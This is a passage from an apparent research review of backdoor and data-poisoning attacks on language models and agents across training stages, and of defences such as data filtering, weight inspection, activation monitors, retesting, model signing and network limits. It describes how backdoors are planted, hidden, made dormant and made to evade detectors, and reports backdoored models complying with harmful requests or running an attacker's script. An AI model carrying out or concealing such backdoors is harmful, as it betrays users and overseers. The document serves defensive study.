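A malicious participant can't teach a frozen extractor to recognise a new pattern, which ought to help the defender. *Let's focus* (Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues, 2026) shows that the attacker can instead look for a trigger that the extractor already represents somewhat like the target class. Across nine datasets of images and text, three of them medical, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on average and 96.7% at best. Because such a trigger exploits features that existed before the attack, it is especially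 important to check how often it also fools an unpoisoned model.

Freezing the extractor also preserves any backdoor already in it, as it did with Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor. A developer who freezes the extractor to limit what participants can change therefore has to trust its supplier more.

### Participants who hold only part of the model

A large model may not fit on one participant's machine, so one solution is for each participant to train and share only a fragment of the weights. In *Backdoor Attack to Giant Model in Fragment-Sharing Federated Learning*, Qi, Ma and colleagues found that a malicious participant could still fit a backdoor into one fragment. Several attackers could also split a backdoor across their fragments, so that each fragment showed little sign of it and the backdoor appeared only when an honest participant put the fragments together. The attacks reached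 success rates close to 100% in about 20 rounds.

Testing one contribution can miss what the contributions will do together, as with the poison that Sanderson and colleagues split between SFT and preference data. Despite their paper's title, Qi and colleagues tested ResNet-34, an image network with about 20 million parameters, so their result is weak evidence of how a backdoor would divide in a large language model.

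Pipeline parallelism is another way to share the work. It splits the model into consecutive groups of layers, and each participant runs one group and passes its outputs to the next. A participant in the middle sees only lists of numbers from the neighbouring layers, not the text of the prompts or answers. According to *Backdoor in the Middle*, a post by the decentralised training company Gensyn, this can give the false impression that such a participant is harmless.

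In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) divided Llama 3.2 1B Instruct into four equal slices, gave an attacker control of the second, and fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance. The attacker wanted the finished model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. With the trigger, the share of safe answers to such requests fell from 80% to 6%. The model still learned the finance task almost as well as without the attack.

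The starting figure was 80% because fine-tuning on finance data without any attack left the model giving unsafe answers to 20% of harmful requests. The attack therefore accounts for 74 of the 94 percentage points.

Ersoy and colleagues then trained the finished model to answer harmful requests safely. The backdoor still worked in just over 60% of cases, even though this training covered the kind of request it exploited. By contrast, clean preference training almost completely suppressed a similar SFT backdoor made by Sanderson and colleagues. The two experiments differ in model, attack and safety training, so it isn't clear which difference explains the gap in results. One possibility is that an attacker who controls weights can embed a backdoor more deeply than one who only supplies examples.

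Averaging offered no protection because nobody else held a copy of the attacker's slice. If several participants trained copies of each slice and averaged them, the averaging would dilute the attacker's change, as in ordinary federated learning. The attacker also had to know the base model and which layers they would hold. The base model is hard to keep secret when strangers train it, and Ersoy and colleagues point out that an attacker who didn't know their layers in advance could prepare for every possible slice.

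Timing also mattered here. Later safety training erased the backdoor when the attacker made the whole change at the start of fine-tuning, but not when the attacker added it gradually. This comparison can't show whether the first attack failed because it came early or because it was sudden, but Souly and colleagues' poisoned fine-tuning data also mostly failed when all of it came first.

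## What does a defence that watches one phase see, and what does it miss?

Most published defences check one thing at one point in a model's history, such as the documents before pretraining or the weights after a download. Li and colleagues paired defences with attacks from other phases of fine-tuning and found that the defences rarely worked. An attacker leaves the clearest evidence where they acted, so a check somewhere else may find nothing. The table shows what evidence each kind of attacker leaves for each of five defences.

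| Defence | Author of web text | Publisher of a base model | Supplier of fine-tuning data | Participant in joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | The planted documents | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Inspecting a base model before use | Faint traces, since the behaviour often appears only after SFT | An active backdoor in the weights, much less if it is dormant | Nothing, because the attack comes later | Nothing, if they join later |
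| Screening fine-tuning data | Nothing | Nothing | Examples or labels that look wrong | Nothing, if their data stay on their own machine |
| Watching losses and weight updates | A tiny share of each pretraining step | Nothing from the planting, which happened earlier | Unusually fast learning, or an unusual change in the weights | Their own update |
| Testing the finished model | The behaviour, if a test brings it out | The behaviour, if a test brings it out | The behaviour, if a test brings it out | The behaviour, if a test brings it out |

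### Filtering pretraining text

Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would need to catch nearly all the poisoned documents, because an attack needs so few. The smallest dose they found to have any effect was 2,500 documents. A filter that catches 90% of those leaves 250, and one that catches 99% leaves 25.

Whether 250 documents are still dangerous depends on the planted behaviour. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, 2,500 documents made the largest model produce the harmful command on only 1.4% of prompts in a single run, so the 250 left by a 90% filter might do little or nothing. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor worked with 250 documents and failed with 100. If an attacker planted 2,500 of those, the backdoor would probably survive the 90% filter but not the 99% one, which would leave 25. Neither remainder can be meaningfully compared with the 50 to 90 examples that can backdoor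 a model during fine-tuning, because that threshold applies to a different stage.

The case for near-perfect filtering is stronger when the attacker can plant a lot of text. Hu and colleagues' main experiments used about 500,000 documents. A filter that catches 99% of them would leave 5,000, and it would have to catch 99.95% to leave only 250.

This arithmetic assumes the misses are random, which they probably aren't. If the poison is all written the same way, a filter that misses one document is likely to miss many others. Hu and colleagues' imitated dialogues contain chat formatting that a filter could look for, but their more effective poison is ordinary technical prose.

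False alarms do little harm if a developer deletes flagged documents without reading them. In a corpus of a billion documents, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag a million clean ones, and only about one flagged document in 400 would be poison. Deleting them all would remove only 0.1% of the corpus, a trivial loss for a developer like Ai2, whose ordinary cleaning already removes 96% of crawled documents. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take one person about four working years. A developer that deleted them unread could therefore weaken an attack without ever finding out that it had happened.

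### Looking for an active backdoor in released weights

Research from the past year has made progress on detecting backdoors in downloaded models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of a trigger, without running the suspect model. The researchers fixed the rule before building the test backdoors. The top-ranked token belonged to the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two small language models.

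The method failed in both test cases when the attacker knew the statistic and trained the model to evade it, and the backdoors worked as well as before. The trigger still ranked first somewhere in the weights of each of these models, so a better way of combining the rankings might recover it.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research behind a scanner for open-weight models. The scanner tries to make a model repeat poisoned training examples it has memorised, looks for strings that recur in them, and checks how each string affects the model's outputs and attention. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produce a fixed output, and none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. The scanner also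 reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models whose backdoors produce varying output, in this case insecure code.

This defence works best on fixed trigger phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind it on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, which has no fixed wording. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. That text stood out when the researchers compared the suspect model with another one, but it would not have triggered the backdoor.

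*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) tested whether an AI auditor could recognise models whose weights an attacker had edited directly. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, could inspect the weights and run the model, but had no clean version for comparison. It correctly called 96 of 103 unedited public models clean, but also called 47 of the 114 edited ones clean. The researchers then studied which clues AI auditors used to recognise edited models and built an automatic detector from them. On models held back for testing, the detector caught 91% of the edited ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones.

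All the edited models were variants of three base models, so the detector may do worse on unfamiliar ones. The false-alarm rate is also a problem if backdoors are rare. If one public model in 1,000 had a backdoor, screening 1,000 models would produce about 97 false alarms for the one real case.

*BackFlush* (2026) detects backdoors without searching for the original trigger. It relies on the observation that a model with a backdoor learns a new one faster than a clean model does. The defender gives the suspect model and a clean one examples of an artificial backdoor and compares their losses. This requires a comparable clean model, which someone who downloads an unfamiliar base model may not have.

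### Seven defences against dormant behaviour

Dormant behaviour is harder to find than an active backdoor. Jin and colleagues tested seven defences against Poison-then-Hide, their attack on image encoders. Without any defence, the attack success rate (ASR) on satellite photos was 87% after the user fine-tuned on clean data.

Neural Cleanse and DECREE, which try to reconstruct a trigger from the model, flagged none of the five released encoders. After fine-tuning, Neural Cleanse flagged one of the five, but the attacker's target class was not among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious. DeDe, which screens incoming images, rejected 79–89% of clean ones. MARTINI reconstructs triggers and retrains the model to resist them, but the attack success rate was still 81.5% after clean fine-tuning.

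Pruning the released encoder lowered the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning to 60%. Pruning the fine-tuned model instead lowered the ASR to 20%, but also reduced accuracy from 93% to 62%. Further training on clean data restored the accuracy but raised the ASR to 48%.

MIMIC, which trains a replacement with the help of a reference encoder, did better than the paper's summary suggests, but it worked well only for a defender who already had a trustworthy encoder. With a clean reference, using MIMIC after the user's fine-tuning cut the ASR to 0.3%, and it rose to only 7% after further clean training. When the defender used MIMIC before fine-tuning, the ASR later rose to 20%. With a pruned copy of the suspect encoder as the reference, the corresponding figures after further training were 25% and 47%.

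CLIP-Inspector was the clear success, though it works only on the CLIP family of image encoders. It reconstructs triggers using pictures unrelated to the user's task, then uses those triggers to repair the model. It flagged all five attacked CLIP models and cut the attack success rate to about 2%, with clean accuracy at 95%. Five models is a small test, but it shows that at least some backdoors activated by fine-tuning can be detected.

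### Screening fine-tuning data

Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrail models (language models trained to flag unsafe content) on the poisoned traces they had used to train agents. When the attacker supplied the traces directly, no guardrail caught more than 8% of them. GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught the most but also flagged 52% of the clean tool-use traces, because retail conversations naturally contain addresses and card numbers.

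The guardrail AprielGuard did much better when the poison came from instructions hidden in web pages. It caught 69% of the poisoned web data with no false alarms, presumably because the hidden instructions were still in the traces. It caught only 10% of the equivalent data for the tool-using agent.

Boisvert and colleagues argue that enough poison would remain after screening for the attack to work. For the web agent, they calculate that 372 of the 1,242 poisoned samples would be left, although a 69.3% detection rate leaves about 381. They compare their figure with the 225 samples at which the agent first showed the planted behaviour. But that experiment used a different trigger, and its attack success rate did not reach 99% until there were 454 samples, so it is hard to say how effective 381 would be.

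Their argument is stronger for the tool-using agent. The guardrail that caught the most poison would still leave 158 of the 200 poisoned traces in the data, and 100 directly poisoned traces had been enough for an ASR of 97%. However, they counted a detection only if the guardrail flagged the exact step containing the hidden instructions. A developer who discarded every trace with any flag would remove more of the poison, but also about half of the clean data.

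Other attacks leave even less for a content filter to find. Jian and Yang's poisoned images had correct labels, and Clarke and colleagues used lists of numbers containing no German to teach a model to write German. Screening each supplier separately can also miss poison that works only when combined with poison from another stage. Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion".

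### Anti-Backdoor Learning and its assumption

A developer who watches training can measure how quickly the model learns each example. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) based a defence for image classifiers on this in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, and the loss on poisoned pictures always fell faster than the loss on clean ones, because a trigger that always comes with the same label is easier to learn than the difference between cats and dogs. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned pictures was almost zero after two passes through the data.

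Simply deleting the examples with the lowest loss would not work. Some poisoned examples have a high loss, and after enough training many clean ones have a low loss. The defence therefore starts by widening the gap. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\,\ell\,\big]$$

where ℓ is the loss on one example and γ is a threshold, set at 0.5. Above the threshold, training reduces the loss as usual. Below it, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. This holds clean examples near the threshold, while poisoned ones tend to drop through it because the model learns them so fast.

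The defence then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. For the remaining epochs, it trains the model normally on the rest and raises the loss on that 1%. That 1% can be enough even when far more of the data is poisoned, because the poisoned examples all link a trigger to the same label.

The defence cut the average ASR across ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98% to 8%, and accuracy on clean pictures was slightly higher than without it. On a dataset with no poison, it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. It was weaker against a trigger blended into the whole picture, where the ASR was 16–25% depending on the dataset. With 70% of the data poisoned, two of four attacks still had an ASR above 60%.

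The defence fails when poisoned examples are not the easiest ones to learn. In Churina and colleagues' experiments, a model's belief in a false claim often changed only after long training. Boisvert and colleagues found that web agents had difficulty learning a trigger made of random-looking characters. Its attack success rate was 8.4% with 5% poison and 59% with 25% poison, while a natural-language trigger reached 98.2% with 5% poison. Li, Koren and colleagues could reply that a backdoor that is hard to learn is also weak, which was true of this one at 5% poison but less so at 25%.

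Defences that watch one phase face further difficulties with language models. Pretraining often uses each document only once, so there may be no later pass to undo what the model learned from it. During fine-tuning, a pretrained model may have a low loss on many clean answers from the start. The poisoned examples that plant a preference may also share no single output. If the backdoor was already in the base model, the fine-tuning data contain no poisoned examples.

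### What weight updates reveal

Another approach is to check how training changes the weights. In *PoTS* (2025), an auditor verifies a trainer's updates one at a time, using only the previous checkpoint. The auditor can check randomly chosen steps to reduce the work. In most of the language models tested, the check could detect a backdoor attack when as few as 10% of the samples in a training step were poisoned.

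That could expose a dishonest trainer who puts a lot of poison in one step. The evidence doesn't extend to someone who only writes web pages, because even poison that fills 0.1% of the corpus is far below that level. The 100 traces that backdoored Boisvert and colleagues' tool-using agent were only 2.5% of its training data.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, look at the total change from a trusted base model. They first fine-tune reference models to comply with harmful requests, to refuse them, or to do ordinary tasks. They then describe an unknown model's change in weights, ΔW, as a mixture of the average harmful change μ_C and the average harmless change μ_N:

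$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_C\,\mu_C + \gamma_N\,\mu_N, \qquad s = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C + \gamma_N}$$

A high score s suggests harmful fine-tuning. The researchers measure its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. When 5% of the fine-tuning examples taught harmful compliance, the AUROC was 0.995. It was 0.998 when the harmless models were fine-tuned on the same harmful requests paired with refusals, so the method was detecting what the model had learned to do rather than the topic of the data.

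The method did much worse on triggered backdoors. Its AUROC was 0.232, which means that backdoored models usually looked *less* harmful than clean ones. Adding models with the same kind of backdoor to the references raised the AUROC to 0.721, though it ranged from 0.56 to 0.99 across base models. The method is very good at detecting fine-tuning that weakens refusals, but to find a backdoor, a defender needs to know roughly what kind to expect.

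### The weight-difference detector and its false alarms

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the change in weights to monitor a model while it runs. They subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and extract the directions in which the weights changed most. During normal use, the method records how strongly the model's activations align with each direction. It later flags any input whose alignment falls outside the recorded range. Across nine kinds of backdoored language model, it caught 93–100% of triggered prompts and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary ones.

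Boisvert and colleagues tested this detector on their agents. It flagged 100% of the malicious cases, but also 97% of benign tasks for the tool-using agent and 100% for the web agent. A detector that flags everything will catch every attack, so the perfect detection rate is little evidence that this one can tell attacks from benign tasks.

A short calculation helps to explain the difference. Suppose the detector has recorded n − 1 normal inputs and the next one comes from the same source. On any one direction, the new input has a 1/n chance of being the highest so far and a 1/n chance of being the lowest. With t directions, this gives

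$$\text{false-alarm rate} \;\lesssim\; \frac{2t}{n}$$

Zhong and Raghunathan's standard settings use 40 directions per layer, or 1,280 for a model with 32 layers. With these settings, the limit is about 26% after 10,000 inputs and falls to 1% only after 256,000. Actual rates can be much lower, as they were in the original tests. The limit applies only if later inputs resemble the recorded ones.

For the web agent, Boisvert and colleagues recorded 10,000 traces from a different collection of web tasks. If they used similar settings, a shortage of traces can't explain a false-alarm rate of 100%, so the tasks must have differed too much. For the tool-using agent, they recorded only 1,000 samples, mostly of general tool use, and tested it on airline tasks. They blame that mismatch, but a shortage of data may have contributed too, because with so few samples the limit on the false-alarm rate would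 be above 100%.

The detector also needs a copy of the weights from before the attack. In the two-weight model, a backdoored base model has a trigger weight of 10 both before and after clean fine-tuning, so the difference is zero. When Zhong and Raghunathan analysed the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

### Testing the finished model

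Ordinary ability tests don't detect a well-made backdoor. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned agents chose the right first token of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent. To detect the backdoor, a tester has to find the trigger, or at least a side effect of the attack.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tried to make models reveal their own triggers by repeatedly using a model's reply as its next prompt. Detection rates for the six models ranged from 0% to 7%, but these appear to be rates per reply. Each model had 20 conversations, and five of the six models produced a trigger in at least one of them. The model with the highest rate did so in half of its conversations. The test was unusually favourable to detection, since 80% of the user messages in the training data were trigger prompts. A real tester also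 wouldn't know which of the model's sentences was the trigger.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a collection of about 800 backdoored models to test methods for finding triggers. The defender knows what behaviour to look for but has no clean copy of the model. The simplest method tries about 24,000 tokens one by one and ranks them by how often they produce the behaviour. It ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 cases. Three sophisticated searches, which use gradients to construct an input that produces the behaviour, never found the trigger, only strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons.

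The simple method works only if the researchers have added the real trigger to the list. A defender could test every token in the vocabulary, but testing longer phrases quickly becomes impractical, because 24,000 tokens make 576 million possible pairs. Testing tokens also can't identify a trigger if almost anything sets off the behaviour, as in one model where 97% of random tokens did. Hughes and colleagues found that they could remove most false candidates while keeping nearly all the real triggers by measuring how each token affects the link between the model's weights and its behaviour.

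Backdoors sometimes had side effects that a tester could notice. Some backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, differed by up to 10 percentage points from those of clean models fine-tuned the same way. The names of other American politicians also triggered a backdoor tied to Joe Biden, with an ASR of up to 97%. Hiding a backdoor can also make it less effective. When Hughes and colleagues trained models to keep their ordinary behaviour as close as possible to the original, the average ASR of backdoors that disable refusals was about 9%, compared with 39% without this constraint.

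A developer can also monitor the model's internal activations after release. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers called linear probes detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. Some of these probes needed no examples of the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan had less success with similar probes on a model poisoned through RLHF. The probes distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but could not fully separate prompts with the trigger from those without it.

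Guardrails that check an agent's inputs and actions as it works did little to stop Boisvert and colleagues' attacks. For the web agent trained on data from poisoned pages, LlamaFirewall lowered the attack success rate from 92% to 85%, and Granite Guardian did not lower it. For the tool-using agent, the rate stayed at 100% with either guardrail.

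## What would a defence across all stages have to check?

Each training stage can invalidate the results of earlier checks. A base model may pass a safety test and fail the same test after fine-tuning, and two datasets that look harmless separately may do damage together. A defence that covers all stages has to repeat its tests whenever the weights change. It also needs records that link the file a user runs to the model that was tested.

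### Testing again after every change

Gloaguen and colleagues advise users to test a model's safety after fine-tuning it instead of relying on published results for the base model. In their experiments with FAB, the planted behaviour appeared within a few hundred steps, so a user who tests early can stop before paying for the whole run. A full run on their 1-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes on a single processor, which would cost about 70 cents at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assumed for Olmo 3.

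Retesting also catches damage that doesn't come from the base model. Li and colleagues reproduced an attack in which a customer of a fine-tuning service overtrains a model on ten harmless questions and answers. The share of harmful requests refused fell from 74% to 6% for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and from 100% to 22% for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B. A content filter would find nothing wrong with the training data, but testing the finished model on 50 harmful requests was enough to reveal the change.

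The number of prompts a retest needs depends on how often the behaviour appears. If it appears in a share p of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent answers is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

This reaches 95% when n is about 3/p. It takes about 75 prompts to find advertising that appears in 4% of answers, and about 750 if it appears in 0.4%. The prompts also need to go beyond the user's own task, because someone who fine-tunes a model on code and tests it only on code may never see an advertisement.

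The formula also shows why retesting is weak against triggers. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would therefore need at least 5,000 samples for a good chance of seeing the command. The keyword version of FAB also stays hidden after fine-tuning unless the tester happens to use the keyword.

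### Noise and quantisation as quick tests

Users may want to look for dormant behaviour before they fine-tune. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the weights or quantising them to 4 bits, and then running the safety tests. They tried this on the 1-billion-parameter model they prepared to insert advertising, and on versions prepared with only part of the attack. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the brand. Noise strength is the size of the noise added to each layer.

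| How the attacker prepared the model | Undisturbed | 8-bit | 4-bit | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Noise 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FAB | 0.3 | 0.4 | 91.8 | 0.6 | 11.6 | 99.1 | 97.7 |
| Simulated fine-tuning only | 0.3 | 0.3 | 55.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 94.5 | 95.6 |
| Noise only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 19.4 |

At sufficient strength, both tests exposed the full attack more clearly than fine-tuning on medical questions, which brought out the brand in only about 44% of answers. But 8-bit quantisation and weak noise revealed nothing, so a user who tried only one mild disturbance would have been falsely reassured. A positive result also doesn't prove that fine-tuning would activate the behaviour. In models prepared with noise only, strong noise brought it out in 19.4% of answers, but fine-tuning never did.

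These results come from one small model and a behaviour that clean models almost never show. Disturbing the weights might also make a clean model refuse less, so a test for harmful compliance needs to compare the suspect model with a clean one disturbed in the same way. The experiments also didn't include an attacker who expects these checks and trains the model to pass them.

Anyone who plans to run a quantised model should test that exact file, because quantisation can activate planted behaviour, as it does in Zhan and colleagues' attack.

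### Testing stages together

An attacker can poison a three-stage pipeline in seven ways: each stage alone, each of the three pairs, or all three together. Testing stages one at a time covers only three of the seven. Sanderson and colleagues call for audits of the whole pipeline for this reason, although they tested only three combinations on their own three-stage pipeline. A developer could run such an audit by planting a harmless backdoor in copies of the training data and measuring how much of it remains in the finished model.

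Training runs can share their early stages, which saves some of the cost. One clean and one poisoned SFT model lead to four DPO models and then eight PPO models. That makes 14 stage runs, including a clean control, compared with 9 for testing each stage separately. But the full set for k stages takes

$$2 + 4 + \dots + 2^k = 2^{k+1} - 2$$

runs, so Olmo 3's six stages would need 126, compared with 27 for separate tests.

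Even three stages are expensive to test at full size. At $2 per processor-hour, everything after Olmo 3's base model cost about $440,000. If its three post-training stages each cost the same, 14 stage runs would cost about $2.1 million, or three quarters of the cost of the entire model.

Testing a smaller model would be cheaper but could miss an attack that works on larger ones. Qwen3 1.7B resisted the combined attack on SFT and PPO that succeeded on Sanderson and colleagues' larger models. A better way to save money is to test fewer combinations. Attackers with different triggers barely helped each other, which suggests starting with the stages that a single supplier can reach. For Olmo 3, those are the stages that relied on Qwen models.

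### What a signature proves

To sign a model, the developer computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Users recompute the hashes and compare them with the signed list. According to Google (2025), this lets them verify that they are running exactly the model its developers created. Signing protects against a malicious download site, one of the risks that Zhang, Xiao and colleagues identified.

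A valid signature doesn't show that a model behaves well. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, because these depend on the data and the training. If a developer unknowingly pretrains a model on poisoned text and then signs it, the backdoored model will have a valid signature.

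Besides signed model files, CoSAI describes signed claims about how a model was made, what inputs were used, and properties such as its test score. With a signed test result, a downstream user could identify exactly which file the developer tested. The user still has to trust the signer, since a false claim can have a valid signature. The claim should also list the attacks the test covered. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues provides standard terms for this, but it is a reference work, and a model can't be certified against it.

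The timing of the signature also matters. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between the end of training and its release. *Sentry* (2025) likewise calls for integrity checks at every step. *Case Study* (2025), from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), describes a prototype for the model-sharing site Kaggle that automatically signs models when their authors upload them and records each signature in a public log. This is convenient for authors, but it can't detect tampering that happened before the upload.

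Basic model signing is already in use. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a common format for it. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025. Signed records of how a model was made are further behind, and in September 2025 CoSAI still listed them as a planned addition to the main signing software.

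Many people also download and run a quantised version of a model, often made by a third party, instead of the file the developer signed. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of one popular quantised format on Hugging Face. Of the 198 that contained a model, none included enough information for an outsider to rebuild the file and confirm that it came from the original weights.

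The missing information is fairly minor. Liu and Tsai studied four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs, and could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published details. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of the eight files they tried to rebuild matched exactly on one common type of processor. They also found a compiler setting that produced identical files on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Rebuilding can only verify the conversion, so it would not detect malicious original weights that were converted correctly.

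### Data records and saved checkpoints

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face list their training datasets, and 29.6% name a base model. Most of these models are obscure, so the figures for widely used ones may be higher. A record of training data doesn't stop poisoning, but if someone discovers that a dataset is poisoned, its users can use the record to find out which models to retrain.

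Saved checkpoints are also useful after an attack. If a model fails a test, the developer can run the same test on the checkpoint from each stage to see where the behaviour first appeared, and go back to an earlier version. Storage is cheap compared with training. At two bytes per weight, a copy of Olmo 3's 32 billion weights takes 64 gigabytes, so copies from all six of its stages would fit on an ordinary hard drive.

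A behaviour can first appear at a later stage than the one the attacker poisoned. Hu and colleagues' backdoor came from pretraining text but mostly became visible after clean SFT. To avoid blaming the wrong supplier, the developer could repeat SFT on the same data with a different base model. If the behaviour doesn't return, the original base model is the most likely source.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a "proof of training data" for buyers who do not want to take the developer's records on trust. The developer hands over the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints, and a verifier repeats segments of the run to check that each checkpoint leads to the next. Repeating only a few segments saves money but can miss a small deception. If the developer falsified one segment out of 1,000, a random sample of ten has a 1%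 chance of including it.

Proof of training data is still a research method. Ai2 publishes much of what a verifier would need for Olmo 3, but few other developers do the same for their models. Even a perfect proof would show only what data the developer used. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents would look like ordinary technical text in that data, though anyone who later learned the trigger could search for them.

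### A trusted stage near the end

A developer can't vet everyone who publishes on the web, but it may be able to control the last training stage completely, using its own data and machines. In Sanderson and colleagues' three-stage experiment, clean DPO blocked a backdoor planted during SFT that the DPO data directly opposed.

Similar training often failed in Li and colleagues' experiments. They planted a backdoor that makes models comply with harmful requests, then trained the models to refuse such requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with.

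| Model | With trigger, before | With trigger, after | Without trigger, before | Without trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, base | 84 | 86 | 78 | 70 |
| Llama 3B, base | 96 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Llama 3B, instruct | 82 | 88 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 4B, base | 64 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 4B, instruct | 56 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Only the instruction-tuned Qwen model clearly improved. After the repair, the Llama 3B base model complied with every harmful request, even without the trigger. Li and colleagues recommend checking whether a model already refuses reliably before attempting this kind of repair. That check isn't enough, because the instruction-tuned Llama model refused every request without the trigger yet kept its backdoor. Pruning was no more dependable, cutting the backdoor's success rate from 84% to 44% in one model but raising it from 64% to 98% in another.

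A trusted stage can also activate dormant behaviour even if its data is clean, as DPO did with FAB's advertising. Gloaguen and colleagues also trained a FAB model to match the output probabilities of a clean one, a method called distillation. The advertising then appeared in 7% to 17% of answers, depending on the dataset, although the clean model did not have this behaviour.

A late training stage is therefore most likely to help when its data directly contradict the planted behaviour, so the developer needs some idea of what that behaviour is. The developer also needs to test the model afterwards and then leave the weights unchanged, since merging or quantising them could change the model's behaviour again.

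### Limits on what an agent may do

Hu and colleagues' backdoor makes an agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so even a tester who found the backdoor could not know what it would eventually do. But the attack fails if the agent can't connect to that server, so a rule that allows connections only to approved addresses blocks the attack regardless of the trigger or the stage at which the attacker planted the backdoor.

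Such a rule doesn't have to recognise a suspicious command, which the guardrails tested by Boisvert and colleagues mostly failed to do. Blocking the connection is more dependable than asking a person to approve each command. With the ordinary trigger, Hu and colleagues' largest agent produced the harmful command in about half of single attempts. At that rate, a reviewer who misses one harmful command in 100 has a 64% chance of letting at least one through over 200 encounters with the trigger.

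These limits reduce what the agent can do. An agent that installs software has to download things, so its operator might approve particular sources, or run the agent on a temporary machine with no passwords or private files. Limits also can't prevent every harm. An agent that handles refunds could still misuse its permission to issue them, and network rules don't stop a chatbot from recommending the attacker's product. The case for limits is based mainly on how the attacks work, not on experiments. Li and colleagues list monitoring agents' tool use and limiting their permissions among the defences that still need work.

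### Who can do what, and at what cost?

| Measure | Laboratory that runs every stage | Downstream user with only a checkpoint | Coordinator of joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retesting | After every stage | After fine-tuning, and on the exact file to be used | Regularly, on the combined model |
| Testing combinations | Post-training stages, or all stages on a smaller model | Not possible for earlier stages | Simulated groups of malicious participants |
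| Signatures and records | Creates them for each stage | Checks the signature and records any new data | Logs who sent each update, but may not see the data behind it |
| Trusted late stage | Yes | Yes, with carefully checked data | Yes, on its own machines |
| Limits on agents | In its own products | Wherever the user deploys the model | Only if it also deploys the model |

The laboratory has the most options, but it depends on outside data. A downstream user can do little about how the model was made and should concentrate on testing the final model and restricting what it can do. A coordinator has to watch the participants as well as the data. Sanderson and colleagues cite work in which untrusted participants used the answers they generated for training to poison reinforcement learning that relied on automatically checked rewards.

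The most thorough checks of the whole chain are too expensive, since testing every combination of Olmo 3's stages would mean pretraining the model a second time. The usual solution is to put the most effort where outsiders have the most access and the model could do the most harm. That works well here because retesting, checking signatures and restricting an agent's network access cost little enough to do every time. Developers can then reserve tests of combined stages for cases such as a single supplier that contributes to several stages, or a model that will run commands on people's computers.

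But a developer can follow this advice only if it knows how exposed it is. Ai2 can trace its synthetic data only one step back, and someone who downloads an undocumented checkpoint knows even less. When a model's history is this unclear, more testing may not show whether it has been compromised, and it is safer to keep the model away from anything it could seriously damage.
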